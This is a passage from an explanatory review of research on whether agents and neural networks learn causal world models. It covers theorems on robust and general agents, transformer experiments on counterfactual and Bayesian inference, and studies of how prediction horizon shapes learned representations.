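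| Reversed | P(high), if warm | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Such models usually store a probability *p* as its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In these units, the causal model's parameters have to move a distance of 2.15 and the reversed model's 1.96, so we expect the reversed model to adapt slightly faster.

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other structured models, although their updates were concentrated in the modules the intervention affected. The researchers gave these models a separate module for each factor, which an ordinary network doesn't have.

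### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a more general result that doesn't depend on how an agent works or how it learned. The agent may observe part of its environment, then makes a decision and receives a score, called its utility. Before the decision, someone changes the environment by a "local" intervention, which sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables. The change can also be a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows the change but can't practice in the changed environment.

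If the agent makes the best decision under every such mixture, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If its expected utility falls short of the best possible by at most δ, they determine an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and weak arrows may be missing. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

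- The agent's decision does not influence the environment variables that affect the utility.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so no single decision is always right.
- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all.
- Whoever recovers the causal model knows what the variables are and how the utility depends on them.

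The garden example shows how the proof works. An agent chooses between boots and sandals without looking outside. Boots score 1 on wet ground and 0 on dry ground, and sandals score the reverse. We want to find *p*, the probability of wet ground when someone prevents rain, from the agent's choices alone. The true value is 0.3, because the sprinkler still runs on 30% of days.

We tell the agent that someone will prevent rain with probability *q* and will otherwise wet the ground with a hose. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*) for sandals and *qp* + (1 − *q*) for boots. These are equal when

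*p* = 1 − 1/(2*q*)

If *q* is small, the agent chooses boots. As we raise *q*, it switches to sandals at 0.71, which gives *p* = 0.3. Two more mixtures are enough to recover the rest of the model:

| With probability *q* | Otherwise | Switch at *q* = | Implied P(wet) in the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone prevents rain | Someone hoses the ground | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| Someone makes it rain | Someone dries the ground | 0.50 | 1 |
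| Nobody intervenes | Someone hoses the ground | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The first two probabilities differ, so rain affects the ground. Causal graphs have no loops, so the ground can't also affect rain. If *r* is the probability of rain, then 0.44 = *r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = 0.2. For longer chains of causes, the proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back one cause at a time.

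The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments because in a few finely tuned ones a cause never affects the best decision. For example, if only an outcome's average matters to the agent, a variable that changes how much the outcome varies but not its average won't affect the best decision.

The theorem is about the information in the agent's choices, not how its activations are arranged. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy, the rule that gives its decision in each situation, "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. An enormous lookup table of the right footwear for every mixture would meet this description. So would a network that stores the reversed tables for the garden and a note of which way the arrows point, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the causal tables whenever someone intervenes. A researcher who probed this network's stored values would find 0.44 and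 0.68 instead of 0.2 and 0.3. Robust behavior is therefore evidence that a causal model can be recovered from the network, but an interchange intervention could still show that the network's computation doesn't follow the causal graph.

Few networks are likely to meet the theorem's condition in full. The garden monitoring network, for example, fails when someone uses a hose. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to still reveal some causal knowledge, but not the complete model.

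The theorem also implies that if a learner has seen only undisturbed data that fit both causal directions, no method can guarantee good performance after every change without further assumptions. Data from changed environments can help, even without labels. For example, if people start writing more sevens, the distribution of images changes too, which is evidence that the intended digit causes the image.

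### New goals in the same environment

In the theorem about robust agents, the environment varies and the utility stays fixed. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and that the effects of actions don't change over time. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences.

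Suppose that the agent succeeds at all these goals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, the agent's policy determines an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.075. With 10,001 subgoals, it is at most about 0.007. An agent that achieves very long goals must therefore encode accurate probabilities in its policy, even if it fails fairly often.

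The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability. We let the agent choose between two goals, that the door opens at most 30 times in 100 presses or that it opens more than 30 times. Each goal requires a different first action, so we can tell from that action which goal the agent chose. A competent agent will choose the more likely one. We then repeat the test with other limits. If the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" when the limit reaches about 30, the door opens on about 30% of presses.

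This does not work for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can always make the best choice without its policy revealing anything about the size of these probabilities. They also tested a simpler version of their method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every length, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

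The recovered model predicts the effects of the agent's actions, but it may leave out causal relations within a single state. Suppose an agent receives an hourly report on whether it is raining and whether the ground is wet. It can learn how each action changes the next report, and plan for any goal, without learning whether rain wets the ground or wet ground brings rain. It would need to know this only if something outside its model changed, for example if a neighbor started using a hose. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals.

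They also point out that their method and a probe can disagree when an agent has a good world model but plans badly, because the probe could find knowledge that the agent's behavior doesn't reveal. Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of the 2024 theorem to decisions that affect the environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) deals with agents that can't observe everything.

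### Counterfactual questions about invented causal models

Neither theorem shows that training will produce such an agent. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether a transformer can learn causal models by predicting text that describes interventions. They used models with four variables, each the sum of a constant, a little random noise, and the earlier variables multiplied by weights. The four constants and six weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the researchers constructed all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible models. Each model has a four-letter name.

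The training text contained two kinds of string. A "data" string contained a model's name, interventions on up to two variables, and the noisy results. An "inference" string contained a model's name, one or two observations, up to two interventions, and the correct counterfactual answers.

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose V2 is V1 plus noise, and we observe V1 = 2 and V2 = 2.1. The noise was 0.1, so if V1 had been −1, V2 would have been −0.9. Someone who ignored the observation would answer −1, the average value of V2 when V1 is set to −1.

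For 1,000 of the models, the 12-layer transformer was trained on only data strings. On counterfactual questions about these models, its predicted averages were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gives the same answer. The error was almost the same, 0.017, for models with both kinds of string. The transformer can't have memorized the answers for the 1,000 models, so it must have combined what it learned about each one from the data strings with a way of answering questions that it learned from other models.

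Butkus and Kriegeskorte also trained linear probes to read the constants and weights from the activations at the last letter of a model's name. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The probes correctly read V1's constant for nearly every new model, but their best accuracy was only 65% to 77% for the six weights between variables and 50% for V4's constant. Since the transformer's answers were almost perfect, it probably stores some of this information nonlinearly or assembles it at later positions. As with the colors of Othello discs, a researcher who relied on linear probes would underestimate what the network represents.

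To test whether the transformer uses the representation, they changed its activations until the probe's reading of the weight from V1 to V2 went from 0 to 1. In the published example, the transformer's answers changed to match a causal model with the new weight. This is good evidence that the edit acted on something the transformer uses as a causal weight. But the edit was in layer 3, where the probe for this weight was right on only about 40% of new causal models, so it is unclear how fully that layer normally represents the weight.

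The experiment refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict can't learn to answer causal questions, but it doesn't show that a network will find causal direction by itself. In every model, the causal order is V1, V2, V3, V4, so the transformer had to learn which arrows existed but not their direction. The text also marked each intervention with a special token and provided worked counterfactual answers for 58,049 models.

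### When networks recover the generating variables

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues on learning many tasks shows that a network can also recover the variables that generated its data without training on interventions. The theorem applies even when the tasks are complicated, nonlinear functions of the hidden variables, but whether a network recovers them depends heavily on its architecture.

Predicting further ahead can have a similar effect. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) trained networks to take a position on a line and a step to the left or right, and predict the new position. Each position and step is a separate symbol, so the inputs don't show which positions are neighbors. With ten positions, there are 28 valid combinations if steps can cover at most one place, and 80 if they can cover up to five. A network can memorize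 either set, or it can learn to put the positions in order and add the step.

Both solutions give perfect answers. The activations in the last hidden layer showed no clear order when the steps were short, but lined up in the order of the positions when the steps were long enough. The length required grew in proportion to the number of positions. Ratzon and Barak attribute the result to a bias toward solutions with few dimensions, and this bias is stronger in deeper networks. As the steps get longer, a single quantity, the position plus the step, accounts for more of the answers, so networks with this bias use it. The short-step data also recorded every action and its result, so including actions in the data was not enough to make the network represent the line.

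In *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, Wang and Boddeti (2022) tested networks that recognize attributes of images. They selected pictures of shapes and faces so that one attribute depended on another in a known way, and trained a separate representation for each attribute. They used another network, trained on synthetic examples, to judge from the paired representations whether the first attribute caused the second, the second caused the first, or neither caused the other. When the dependence was strong, the representations showed the same causal direction as the attributes. This match weakened when the networks overfitted their training data.

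These networks infer attributes from images, which is anti-causal, and compute both representations from the same image, so neither representation causes the other. If each representation closely tracks its attribute, the two will have nearly the same joint distribution as the attributes. The match is therefore evidence that the representations preserve statistical traces of causal direction, but not that the networks derive the effect from the cause.

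### Interventions in ordinary text and reinforcement learning

Ordinary text describes many interventions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte cite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks, then works out what she could do if a cake made her larger or smaller. A language model therefore has more to learn from than the orbital networks, whose training data included no examples of a planet being pushed. But text rarely makes clear whether an action was independent of other causes. People carry umbrellas because they expect rain, so stories where umbrellas and rain occur together don't show what would happen if someone handed out umbrellas at random.

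In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) examined what a network can learn without interventions. Their data came from three small systems, each with one cause, two effects and its own set of symbols. The cause was + or − with equal probability, and each effect matched it with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the system. The network received the three symbols in random order, so their positions did not indicate which was the cause.

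If each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8, one + effect makes a + cause four times as likely as a − cause. Two + effects make it 16 times as likely, and two opposite effects cancel out. The researchers never trained the network to predict one system's cause from both effects, but its predictions there were still much closer to the correct answers than a random baseline, though its errors were about ten times its overall average. When they changed its internal representation of the evidence, its predictions changed roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, so the network had learned a general way to combine evidence about a hidden cause.

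The network also represented the cause differently from the effects. It had found the variable that links the other two but not the direction of the arrows, because a chain in which the first effect causes the "cause", which in turn causes the second effect, would produce exactly the same data. Mohammadpour and Franke stress the general limits to recovering causes from such data.

The order of events can help identify the direction of causation, because later events don't cause earlier ones. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) trained transformers to forecast time series and recovered causal relations from the trained models, more accurately as the data grew larger and more varied. *Models with a Cause* proves that, under standard assumptions, existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of how tokens depend on earlier ones. For ordinary text, however, this would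 be a model of how the text was produced, not of the events it describes.

Putting causes first in the text is not enough either. *CausalNTP* (2026) studied networks that read the values of some variables in a causal model and predict another. Networks trained with ordinary next-token prediction made worse predictions when the order changed at test time, whether or not the training text put causes first. The paper proposes an objective that trains the network to make the same prediction from text in any order as it would from text in causal order. In theory, the smallest circuit that does this predicts a variable from its direct causes alone. Ordinary training instead rewards using a variable's effects as evidence whenever they appear before it, since they help predict it.

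Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions, provides interventions more directly. Language models increasingly learn this way, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) observes that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions. Its approach also trains models to predict how an environment will respond to an action, which rewards them for learning the action's effects.

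An agent can intervene only on what its actions affect, but the theorem about robust agents requires good performance after changes to every relevant variable. An agent that controls a sprinkler can learn by using it that the sprinkler wets the ground, but it can learn what rain does only by observation. If it turns on the sprinkler only on dry days, it never sees what happens when the sprinkler runs in the rain.
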